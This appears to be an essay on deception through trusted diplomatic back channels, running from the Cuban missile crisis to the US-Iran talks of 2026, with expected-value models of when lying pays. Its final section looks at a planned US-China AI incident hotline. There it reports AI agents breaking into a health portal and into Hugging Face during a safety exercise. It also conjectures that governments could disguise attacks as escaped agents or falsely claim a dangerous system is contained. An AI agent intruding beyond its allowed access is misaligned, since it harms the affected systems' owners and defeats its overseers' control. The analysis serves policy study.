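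This is the strongest of the cases for deliberate deception about timing, because unnamed people on Trump's own side admitted it. However, the statement was public and did not pass through a mediator, and no new round of US-Iran talks was scheduled. Araghchi had been meeting European officials in Geneva, and he accused Washington of wrecking that effort as Israel had wrecked the earlier one (Iran International, *US and Israel chose to blow up diplomacy, Araghchi says*).

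### Geneva, February 2026

Talks resumed in early 2026, after Iran's government had killed thousands of people while suppressing protests. By then the United States and Israel were planning an attack. In the table below, the accounts of progress come from Oman News Agency's *Foreign Minister* (2026) and the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Minister says significant progress in US–Iran negotiations* (2026). The details of the attack preparations come from Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026).

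| Date (2026) | The talks | Preparations for attack |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | None | Trump holds back from ordering strikes, then orders a military build-up and secret planning with Israel |
| 6 February | First round, in Oman | Joint planning continues |
| 17 February | Second round, in Geneva, with "good progress" | Joint planning continues |
| About 19 February | Third round a week away | The two governments agree on a possible window, a Saturday |
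| 26 February | Third round, in Geneva, with "significant progress" and technical talks to follow in Vienna the next week | Trump's envoys tell Vance that the gaps remain wide |
| 27 February | The Omani mediator meets Vance in Washington | Trump has made up his mind |
| 28 February | None | The attack begins and kills Khamenei |

Oman's foreign minister Badr Albusaidi, who was mediating the talks, said in an American television interview on 27 February that a peace deal was "within our reach" (CNN's *Mediator said Iran deal was “within our reach” hours before US-Israeli strikes*). He said Iran had agreed to stockpile no enriched uranium and to accept full verification by the IAEA. He added that Iran would dilute its existing stock and turn it into fuel (CBS News' *U.S.-Iran deal is "within our reach," Omani mediator says*). Araghchi had also spoken of "very good progress" after the third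 round (CGTN, 2026). But hours before Albusaidi's interview, Trump had told reporters he was "not happy" with the talks.

American officials told Axios that Iran had refused to give up enrichment in exchange for free reactor fuel, and would not discuss its missiles or its funding of armed groups. They said that Iran's seven-page proposal would have allowed about five times the enrichment capacity set out in the 2015 nuclear agreement. Their account and that of Albusaidi, the mediator, could both be accurate, because Albusaidi was judging whether Iran could accumulate material for a bomb, while Trump wanted an end to enrichment and concessions on missiles as well. Albusaidi may have been right about Iran's offer but wrong about whether Trump would accept it. He was worried enough to fly to Washington to try to delay the attack.

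The evidence does not show that the talks were a sham throughout. Three American and Israeli officials said the talks were initially "not a complete ruse", which implies that they were partly one. In Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026), Israeli officials said Israel would have postponed the strike if Trump had preferred to keep negotiating. Washington had explicitly told Iran that strikes would follow unless there was quick progress. Trump's envoys doubted from the start that they would get a deal, but the threat makes the talks look more like an ultimatum than a pretence.

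The attackers benefited from the appearance of continuing talks, because they wanted Khamenei above ground at his routine Saturday meeting, not in his bunker. Witkoff and his fellow envoy Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, already suspected that no deal was possible when they travelled to Geneva for the third round. Axios writes that going ahead with it "kept the Iranians believing diplomacy was alive". No official quoted in the article called this the purpose of the trip, but with a window for the attack already agreed, it is reasonable to infer that the effect was at least partly intended. Witkoff avoided the question when an Arab official asked him on 27 February whether an attack was imminent.

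Nobody has shown that the Americans agreed to the Vienna meeting as a trick. If they had privately decided it would not happen, Albusaidi unknowingly helped mislead Iran when he announced it. Washington could have agreed to a date just as easily whether or not it meant to attack, so the announcement should have reassured Iran very little.

Iran also had plenty of warning from the build-up, the threats and the attacks of the previous June, so any deception concerned only the day of the attack. Khamenei kept to his routine even after a news article mentioned the possibility of assassinating him. An Israeli intelligence official thought that Iran's leaders did not believe Trump would act.

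Iran could not rely on its neighbours' public statements either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had publicly supported diplomacy while repeatedly urging Trump by telephone to attack.

Much of this account comes from American and allied officials who spoke after the attack, and Axios warned that it could not immediately be verified. In a briefing on the day of the attack, administration officials claimed that Iran was preparing to attack American forces. Axios reported that no intelligence supported this, and that Iran was preparing only to retaliate for the coming Israeli strike.

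### Whether Iran used the talks to gain time

American officials accused Iran of the same kind of deception. One described its strategy in 2026 as "games, tricks, stall-tactics". Iran could gain from delay in the spring of 2025, because it was still adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a weapon, and was about to open a new underground enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations for the first time in 20 years.

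Mekhennet and colleagues report that since 2023 the CIA had been gathering intelligence on Iranian research into faster ways to build a bomb. Neither the CIA nor Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, believed that Iran had started to build one.

The IAEA's declaration supports the charge that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, but it does not prove that Iran was negotiating to hide something. Iran was enriching uranium openly enough for the agency to report the size of the stockpile. The stockpile gave Iran leverage in the talks without Iran deceiving anyone about its size.

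The evidence for 2026 is thinner because Iran had barred inspectors from key facilities since the June strikes. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that without access "any evaluation is partial". American officials claimed that Iran was rebuilding and was hoarding enriched material at a research reactor in Tehran under the pretence of medical work. Outsiders could not check this, and it fits poorly with Washington's earlier claim, recalled in PBS Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026), that the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear facilities.

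The most specific allegation that Iran lied concerns a promise not to execute protesters. Zaken (2026), in *Iran secretly executed thousands despite promise to US*, cites two diplomatic sources who said that Araghchi and President Masoud Pezeshkian privately made this promise to Washington in January. According to Zaken, Western intelligence agencies learned that Iran kept killing people in custody and told their families that they had died in the protests. Trump had presented the promise as an achievement on 14 January, the day he held back from ordering strikes.

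The same sources said that Iran had agreed, through Turkey, to discuss missiles and its support for armed groups. American officials later said that Iran had refused to discuss these subjects in the talks. This is consistent with a broken promise but does not show that Iran made one. If the story about the prisoners is true, Iran used a false private assurance to help put off an attack. But the story remains an allegation, because it came from unnamed sources in an Israeli newspaper while Netanyahu was pressing for war.

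### What Iran demanded, and what happened to the mediators

Just after the American strikes of June 2025, Araghchi said that the United States had "betrayed diplomacy", Dawn reported. In July he demanded "a firm guarantee" against further attacks before any new talks, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran ready to resume talks in exchange for pledge* (2025). One of his deputies said Washington would have to start "rebuilding Iran's trust", the Arms Control Association noted. Iran still resumed talks in February 2026, under an explicit threat of attack. It needed to avoid another war and could hardly refuse, so Washington kept the channel despite its conduct in June.

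When the second war began, Albusaidi said he was dismayed that serious negotiations had "yet again been undermined". Oman Observer's *Sayyid Badr says he is dismayed* (2026) also quotes him as telling the United States, "This is not your war." According to Arab News' *Oman foreign minister blames Israel for ongoing conflict*, he claimed in *The Economist* that the two sides had twice in nine months been "on the verge of a real deal". He knew better than most people what each side had offered, but he could not see the military planning and had an interest in believing that his own work had nearly succeeded.

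On 1 March Iranian forces attacked the Omani port of Duqm, which American forces also use, despite Oman's role as a mediator. In *Qatar Strongly Condemns Iranian Attacks on Duqm Port in Oman* (2026), Qatar's Foreign Ministry called this a "cowardly targeting" of a country that was actively mediating.

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April and hosted the next talks, which Vance led for the United States. In May Araghchi still said Iran doubted that the United States was serious, according to Fortune (2026). On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. They then met in Switzerland, but fighting resumed on 8 July.

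Oman recovered part of its role. Raufoglu reported in *US Says Iran Acknowledged 'Mistake' In Strait Attacks Ahead Of Oman Talks* that it was to host talks again in July. In August, *Behind the denials* (Vujanovic, 2026) described intermediaries keeping diplomacy going while Washington and Tehran gave conflicting accounts of the talks. Both governments were still willing to use Oman, so neither seems to have concluded that Albusaidi had lied to it. But Iran has now been bombed twice while a meeting was scheduled, so an Omani announcement of another round probably reassures it less than it did in June 2025.

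## When deception through a trusted channel pays

Whether a lie through a trusted channel benefits the deceiver depends on what he gains if it is believed, how likely the other side is to catch it in time, and what he loses if it is caught. After June 2025, Iran had good reason to distrust American offers to negotiate, but it still resumed talks in February 2026. The Soviet Union lost more by giving false assurances about Cuba, because Kennedy would not take Khrushchev's word that the missiles were leaving.

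### The cases side by side

The table leaves out honest misunderstandings, such as the one between Scali and Feklisov. It counts each deception as lasting from the first misleading message until the other side knew it had been misled or had strong reason to think so.

| Case | What the sender hid | Did the messenger know? | Evidence of deception | What exposed it | How long it held | Cost to the sender |
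|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet assurances about Cuba, 1962 | Missiles bound for the island | Gromyko yes, Dobrynin no, Bolshakov probably not | Proven | U-2 photographs | Six weeks from Dobrynin's first promise | Bolshakov's channel, and American checks on the withdrawal |
| Kennedy's denials of the Jupiter bargain, 1962 | A private promise to Khrushchev | Rusk and McNamara yes, McNaughton probably not | Proven, with an admission | Memoirs, then Sorensen's admission | More than 26 years | Almost none in Kennedy's lifetime |
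| Kissinger and the ceasefire, 1973 | Extra time he had offered Israel | No go-between, as Kissinger negotiated in person | Strong | Continued fighting, then American and Israeli documents | Suspicion within a day, documents after decades | A Soviet threat to act alone, and a nuclear alert |
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops across the Line of Control | Sharif probably not, at Lahore | Proven for the army, disputed for Sharif | Indian troops, Pakistani briefings, recorded calls | About ten weeks after Lahore | A forced retreat and the loss of the hotel talks |
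| Musharraf's pledge, 2002 | Possibly, that he would let infiltration resume | Armitage believed the pledge | Alleged | Renewed crossings | Some months | Little beyond Indian distrust |
| Russia's dirty-bomb calls, 2022 | Possibly, that Ukraine had no such bomb | Unknown for Shoigu | Alleged | Western assessments, then inspectors | Less than a day | Little that outsiders can see |
| Israeli and American statements, June 2025 | The timing of two attacks | Trump probably yes, his press secretary unknown | Strong, from unnamed officials | The attacks | Two to four days | Iranian demands for guarantees |
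| The planned Vienna talks, February 2026 | An agreed window for an attack | Albusaidi apparently not | Alleged, with partial admissions | The attack | Two days after the announcement | Less trust in the next invitation |

In each of these cases, the receiver discovered the deception through photographs, recorded calls, troops on a hillside or the attack itself, not by judging the messenger's manner. Robert Kennedy doubted Dobrynin's promise in September 1962, but doubting it did not help him locate the missiles.

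The Israeli and American deceptions of June 2025 worked partly because they had to last only a few days. Israel needed Iran to feel safe from Monday to Friday, and Trump needed about two days. Khrushchev had to keep his secret from early September until after the American elections in November, but it came out three weeks before the vote.

### Gain, loss and the risk of discovery

A simple calculation shows why time matters. Let G be what the sender gains if his lie holds until the fait accompli, the point at which the other side can no longer prevent the change. Let L be what he loses if someone catches the lie first, and p the chance of that. His expected gain is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L).

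With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, lying pays if the risk of discovery is below 10/15, or 67%. Suppose the lie must hold for six weeks and the other side has a 10% chance of discovering it each week. The chance that it survives is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the risk of discovery is 47% and lying pays. At 20% a week, the risk rises to 74% and lying no longer pays. The break-even rate is about 17% a week.

The weekly risk of discovery is rarely this steady. The risk for the missile sites in western Cuba was close to zero while the Americans kept their U-2s away from the area, but a single flight in clear weather on 14 October 1962 made discovery almost certain.

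The formula also sets the value of the alternative to lying at zero. At a 10% weekly risk, the lie is worth about 3 on average (0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 5), so a sender with an honest alternative worth more than 3 should take it. Khrushchev had an honest alternative, since the Cubans asked him in August 1962 to announce the deployment. Washington might have blocked an open deployment, but it could not have accused him of lying about it.

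The sender could also have kept the missiles secret without giving any assurances. If silence carried a 12% weekly risk of discovery and the assurances cut it to 10%, the risk over six weeks would fall from 54% to 47%, and the average payoff would rise from about 2 to about 3. But if the assurances also raised the loss from discovery from 5 to 8, because the other leader felt personally betrayed, the average payoff would be about 1.6, which is worse than staying silent. This may well describe Cuba, where the assurances did little to delay the discovery but made the Kennedys harder to deal with afterwards.

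### A longer future, a bigger prize or a deadline

The loss from a failed lie includes the value of the sender's future use of the channel. If he expected to use it for years and valued that use at 10, his total loss would rise from 5 to 15 and his threshold would fall to 40%. The lie with a 47% risk of discovery would no longer be worth telling. This potential loss is the main reason to expect some honesty between governments that know they will have to deal with each other again.

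A large enough gain removes that restraint. If the gain is 50 and the loss is still 15, the threshold is 77%, and even the lie with a 74% risk becomes worthwhile. Khrushchev may have seen Cuba this way, since the missiles could quickly improve the nuclear balance.

A deadline can have the same effect by shortening the time a lie must last. With the original gain of 10 and loss of 5, a lie that has a 20% weekly risk of exposure isn't worth telling if it must last six weeks, but it is if it must last only four, when the total risk is 59%. A deadline may also mean that the channel has little future value to protect. A government that will attack on Saturday has already accepted that the talks may end then, so it gives up little by using them as cover.

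The calculation so far assumes that the sender loses nothing if the lie is exposed after the fait accompli, which is seldom true. Khrushchev, for example, meant to reveal the missiles himself in November. If the sender loses the channel's future value of 10 in either case, a prize of 10 leaves him with nothing, and he has no reason to lie even if there is no risk of early exposure. A prize of 50 leaves him 40, which would justify a risk of early exposure of up to 73%. When a lie is certain to be exposed eventually, the channel's value deters small deceptions much more than large ones.

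The political scientist Robert Axelrod reached a similar conclusion in *The rational timing of surprise* (1979), which models when a leader should use a means of surprise and when he should save it for something more important. Decades later, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into a rival's computers. They compared the problem with deciding when to use a double agent to mislead an enemy. A trusted channel resembles a double agent in that one lie may use up its value.

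In their model the owner of such a resource waits until the stakes reach some threshold. Let q be the chance that they reach it in a given year, A the average gain when they do, and w the weight he puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. The resource survives to the next year with probability S if he uses it and P if he does not. Its value V is then

V = q(A + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The best threshold maximizes V. Suppose w is 0.9, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, and a channel has a 90% chance of surviving a year of honest use and a 10% chance of surviving a lie. If the six possible stakes run from 1 to 6, the owner should lie when they are 4 or more. If the stakes double at each step, from 1 up to 32, he should lie only when they are 16 or 32. Axelrod and Iliev think international politics is closer to the doubling case, because a few events matter far more than the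 rest.

A patient deceiver would therefore be truthful most of the time. The Kennedys' good experience with Bolshakov over Berlin and Thailand was consistent with an honest government, but also with one waiting until it had enough to gain from lying. No document suggests that Khrushchev was saving Bolshakov for such an occasion.

Axelrod also warned in 1979 that leaders may become overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes are highest. The American estimate of September 1962 fits this warning. Axelrod added that better observation might create more opportunities for deception. The B-2 feint towards Guam in June 2025, for example, relied on public flight tracking.

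The model fits diplomacy imperfectly because its stakes arise by chance, whereas a government that starts a war chooses the date. It also leaves out any punishment for a lie beyond the loss of the resource, so it cannot account for the nuclear alert that followed Kissinger's deception of Brezhnev.

### Reputation and the value of secret words

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, modelled diplomacy as cheap talk between states that interact repeatedly. She argued that a reputation for honesty makes honest communication possible. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. In the terms used above, her argument is about L.

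The aftermath of the Cuban deception supports her, because Washington no longer accepted Khrushchev's word about missiles without outside checks. The Iran talks support her less clearly, because Iran resumed talks eight months after Trump's misleading two-week statement. But Iran was negotiating under threat of attack, and it could agree to meet without believing what the other side said.

The Iranian case also differs from an ordinary bluff because Trump hid his willingness to fight rather than exaggerating it. When a leader is caught bluffing, people discount his later threats. If Iran had learned from June 2025, it should have discounted Trump's reassurances and taken his threats more seriously. Yet an Israeli intelligence official thought that Iran's leaders still did not believe in February 2026 that he would act. Either the lesson didn't last, or they thought that one attack had satisfied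 him.

John Mearsheimer argued in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011) that leaders seldom lie to each other and more often lie to their own people. Rival governments distrust each other on matters of war, so a lie is unlikely to work, while citizens tend to believe their leaders. The Jupiter bargain fits this argument well, since Kennedy kept his promise to Khrushchev and lied to Americans about it. Many of the deceptions between governments were also palters or omissions rather than outright lies, which supports Mearsheimer's case. For example, Gromyko spoke of defensive arms, and Kissinger expressed a real doubt about where the ceasefire line ran.

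Mearsheimer's reasoning applies least well to back channels, where the receiver does trust the person at the other end. If he is right about diplomacy in general, the lies that remain should be disproportionately common in channels like these.

*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Robert Jervis, 1970) helps explain why lies through trusted channels succeed. It distinguishes signals, which a liar can send as easily as an honest government, from indices, which are signs the receiver thinks the sender cannot easily fake. A messenger's evident sincerity looks like an index, but it reveals only what he believes, as with Dobrynin in September 1962.

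Leaders can sometimes communicate more through secret action than through secret messages. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that leaders have used covert action to convey their intentions and put pressure on opponents, as Richard Nixon did with his secret bombing of Cambodia. Most scholars have treated covert action as a poor way to communicate, because it lacks the publicity that makes a commitment believable. But secret bombing still uses up aircraft and invites retaliation, so it is a hard way for a government to feign determination. A private assurance through Bolshakov carried no such losses or risks. Covert action is also better suited to showing resolve than innocence, because no secret raid could have shown Kennedy that there were no missiles in Cuba.

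Governments can also deceive by doing something in public. Joseph and Malis (2026) modelled cover stories, open actions that give people an innocent explanation for a result the government achieved secretly. The open action may attract attention and make exposure more likely before the secret policy succeeds, but it reduces suspicion afterwards. Kennedy's plan to replace the Jupiters with Polaris submarines worked in roughly this way. In January 1963, while the missiles were still in Turkey, the haste to remove them made people in Rome suspect a bargain. Once the missiles were gone, it was easy to believe that the United States had simply retired old weapons.

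Kennedy needed that explanation because he had to keep his secret for so long. He would have wanted to keep it at least until the presidential election of November 1964, two years after the crisis. With a threshold of 67%, the weekly risk of discovery would have had to be about 1% or less. He could hope for a risk that low only because Moscow was helping to hide the bargain.

### What the Berlin documents measured

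Lying through a back channel gains a government little unless leaders give weight to private messages. The best quantitative evidence that they do is Katagiri and Min's study of the Berlin crisis.

They divided their documents into nearly 37,000 passages of about 300 words. People read around 1,900 of these and marked whether each expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House papers, American concern about it. A random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, was trained on these examples to classify the remaining passages by their words. Their list of actions, drawn from 1,601 newspaper articles, contained 91 hostile events. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys and transports. The building of the Berlin Wall counted as one event.

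They then compared the weekly counts. In the long run, one more private threat from a senior Soviet official raised the number of White House documents expressing concern by about 5 to 8% of the average. A hostile act raised it by about 12 to 15%. The estimated effect of a public threat was 2 to 3%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were, which supports the explanation that officials found them noisy.

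The study assumes that if private threats and White House concern rose in or around the same week, the threats probably helped cause the concern. That is reasonable, but a third event could have caused both. The effects were also modest, so a private message was far from a reliable way to change the president's mind. The researchers measured threats, so their results may not apply to reassurances. A leader may take a private threat seriously because ignoring it is dangerous, and still be wary of a private reassurance.

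In a 2018 draft, Katagiri and Min also used October 1973 to illustrate the value of private messages, but the case supports them less than they suggest. They wrote that Washington and Moscow had misread each other's public signals and that private communications, free of posturing, settled the confrontation. They described Brezhnev's threat to act alone as public, but he made it in the private letter that Dobrynin dictated to Kissinger over the telephone. Kissinger's private messages to the Israelis had also helped bring on the confrontation.

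### The alarm of October 1969

Leaders can also suspect a trick where there is none. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river. According to CNA, an American research organisation, Moscow then proposed talks while it reminded listeners of its Mandarin-language radio that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads. Soviet officials denied these threats when asked about them.

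On 21 March the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao Zedong on a direct line that dated from the two countries' alliance. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Lüthi (2012) recounts in *Restoring Chaos to History* that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, was shocked to learn of this and wanted to keep communications open through the foreign ministry. He was not yet very worried, and in April he told Mao that the Soviet threats were an empty show of strength.

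The threats became harder to dismiss in August. A KGB officer asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. The archive's editors see such hints as a Soviet effort to force China into border talks. China's leaders learned from American officials that Moscow was sounding out its allies about an attack.

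Lüthi attributes the events of that year to misunderstanding, poor communication and exaggerated fears. On 11 September Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport, and the border went quiet. Five days later a London newspaper published a new Soviet threat that the KGB had leaked. Mao and Zhou suspected that Kosygin's visit had been a cover for war preparations, and compared it with Japan's diplomacy before the attack on Pearl Harbor. They expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day. When none came, they expected one around 20 October, when the border talks were to open.

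Most of China's leaders left Beijing before the talks. Mao went to Wuhan, and his deputy, Lin Biao, went to Suzhou. Lin ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 planes and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases, as O'Neill reports in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*. China also put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). The talks opened on 20 October and no attack came. Soviet leaders had been undecided about attacking and eventually dismissed nuclear war against such a populous country as unworkable.

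Moscow brought much of this suspicion on itself. It had spent months making threats, denying them and proposing talks, so a sincere proposal looked just like a cover for an attack. A government that wants its offers to be believed should not make threats at the same time, though it then gives up some of the pressure that might bring the other side to negotiate.

China's precautions may have been sensible. Suppose Mao had put the chance of an attack at 5%, and that scattering his forces did China 1 unit of harm but would have prevented 40 units if the attack came. The precaution would then have prevented 2 units of harm on average (0.05 × 40), twice the harm it did, even though the attack would probably never come. By contrast, Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, kept to his Saturday routine while talks continued in February 2026, and was killed.

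The nuclear alert is harder to justify than the evacuation. Moving leaders out of a capital mostly protects them, but an opponent can mistake a nuclear alert for preparation to strike first. If Soviet intelligence had made that mistake, the alert could have helped cause the surprise attack that China feared.

### Why known lies are a poor sample

The table contains only cases in which someone accused a government of deception, so it cannot show how often governments deceive. Exposed lies lead to angry memoirs, official inquiries and books, while an honest message usually leaves only a cable in a file. Even Bolshakov, remembered mainly for the Cuban assurances, had earlier carried Kennedy's promises about tanks in Berlin and troops in Thailand, which Kennedy at least partly kept.

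If lies become famous more often than true assurances, readers can badly overestimate how common lies are. Suppose governments send 1,000 private assurances during crises and 20 of them are lies. If half the lies and 1% of the true assurances become famous, historians will write about roughly ten of each. Someone who read their books would conclude that half the assurances were false, when the real share was 2%. A leader who believed that might respond to a sincere offer in the next crisis as China did in 1969.

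The table also omits lies that nobody uncovered, which creates the opposite distortion, particularly in its last two columns. Deceptions that remain secret last indefinitely and do the deceiver little harm, so the known cases may make lying look shorter-lived and more damaging to the liar than it is. The Jupiter bargain was nearly one of these missing cases. If Sorensen had not spoken in 1989, it might have remained an allegation based on participants' hints and Khrushchev's memoirs.

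A better estimate would require checking every message sent through one channel over several years against what the sender knew at the time. Katagiri and Min included all the relevant State Department telegrams they could find, but they did not record which statements were true. Bolshakov's channel left too few records for such a check.

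## The US-China AI incident channel and how it could be misused

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In mid-November it was still only an agreement, so any account of its misuse is conjecture based on what governments did with earlier channels. It would be a hotline, so it would not depend on trust in one person as Bolshakov's back channel did. But the officials who receive its messages would often have to decide, as Kennedy did, whether to believe a statement about something they could not see.

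### What the two governments have agreed

Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline between the two governments in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

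Five days later the White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry used "AI" in its description of the channel, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The difference is harmless, but it shows how quickly two governments can give different accounts of their agreement.

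*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House made its announcement in a fact sheet, which is a government's own summary and is not binding.

In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the talks, China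 promised more cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Washington had not yet published its own account.

Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It therefore has the same weakness as Kennedy's unwritten promise about troops in Thailand. None of these accounts describes a decision in Shenzhen on how the incident channel would work.

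### What remains undefined

Neither government's announcement explains what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) getting into websites without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

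Before the September summit, Karson and Koh of IAPS, an AI policy institute, wrote a definition of an AI incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. It would cover a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is hacked or misused, and endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response.

According to VOA, the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same in China, Triolo's test would require a notice, but the other two tests probably would not unless the breach did serious harm. Even without serious harm, a government that found a foreign agent in its citizens' health records would urgently want to know who had sent it.

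A government would also want to know about an AI incident soon after it happens. Al-Sayed (2026) writes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some of 2026's AI breaches came to light only months afterwards, and some only because companies reported them. A government cannot warn its rival about an incident that a company has not yet reported.

No federal law specifically requires American companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an article distributed by Project Syndicate. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leading companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord sets no deadline for reporting them and does not require anyone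 to tell a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system, but someone else would have to make it compulsory. The main federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

China's government has far more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that it has trouble using that power to oversee AI. Several agencies share oversight, and some lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. A Chinese official might therefore be able to order a full account of an incident but not to judge whether it was true.

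It is also unclear who would answer a message. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and that China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both leaders should learn of it quickly.

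The existing links between the US and China are too slow for an AI incident. A call on the telephone line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh also note that nobody answered calls on the hotline between the two capitals after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

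### How AI differs from missiles

Private companies developed more than 90% of the leading AI models of 2025, according to an analysis in *The National Interest* summarised in Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً*. Al-Sayed sees this as the main difficulty in copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the round-the-clock link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 for arms-control notices. A government using that link reports on its own actions, but a foreign ministry reporting an AI incident may have heard about it from a company that morning. In 1962 Khrushchev knew where his government's missiles were going, and Soviet planners had to work hard to keep Dobrynin from finding out. A diplomat reporting an AI incident could easily lack the facts without anyone having planned it.

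AI models are also much easier to copy and hide than missiles. A medium-range missile needed a ship, a launcher, trailers and a cleared site, all of which the Americans could photograph. An AI model is a set of files. If someone steals a copy, the original stays where it was, so its owner may not notice. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. Lee and Hedlin point out that these developers know much less about how people use or misuse their models. If someone used such a model in an attack, its developer could truthfully say it knew nothing about the attack.

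The greatest difference is that an AI agent can break into a computer network without anyone telling it to, whereas nobody could have shipped missiles to Cuba by mistake. This makes attribution harder, because investigators must establish both who caused an event and whether anyone intended it. Tracing an intrusion to a company's servers helps establish who caused it but is little help in establishing intent. Some cases also fall between intended and unintended. An officer could give an agent a vague goal and few restrictions, expect it to break in somewhere, and later deny having ordered a break-in.

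### Five conjectures about misuse

A government could pass off a deliberate intrusion as the work of a runaway agent. For example, its hackers might break into a foreign power company and, once the defenders noticed, the government could report through the channel that an experimental system had escaped from a test. This excuse would be plausible because real agents have behaved this way. VOA, citing Reuters, describes nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models breaking into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. The nearest historical case is Kargil in 1999, when Pakistan's army presented an operation by its own soldiers as the work of guerrillas. That story collapsed within weeks because Pakistani officers contradicted it and India had recorded two Pakistani generals on the telephone. A story about a runaway agent might last longer if only a few people knew the truth.

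A false reassurance that a dangerous AI system is contained would resemble the Soviet promises about Cuba in September 1962. The sender might want to stop the other country from cutting network links, or to keep using the system. The sender would not have to lie outright. "We have shut down every server we assigned to it" could be true while a copy ran on rented computers elsewhere. Gromyko used the same method when he spoke about the training of Cubans and left out the missiles. An honest official who did not know about the copy could also send this message.

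The channel could also carry a false alarm meant to slow a rival. A government might falsely report that a training method used in both countries had produced a system its developers could not control, hoping that the other side's companies would stop to investigate. Russia's dirty-bomb calls of 2022 are the closest parallel, since Shoigu was probably trying to change his listeners' policy by frightening them. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. On that view, even a delay of a few months could help whichever side is behind in a close race.

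Rivalry would also make such an alarm hard to believe. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that "they" wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, without making clear whom he meant. Qian argues that anxiety about losing to China makes Americans overreact to selective evidence that confirms their fear. An official who shares this anxiety would probably suspect that any Chinese warning calling for a pause was a trick. Such a warning might therefore do little to slow American companies, whether it was true or false.

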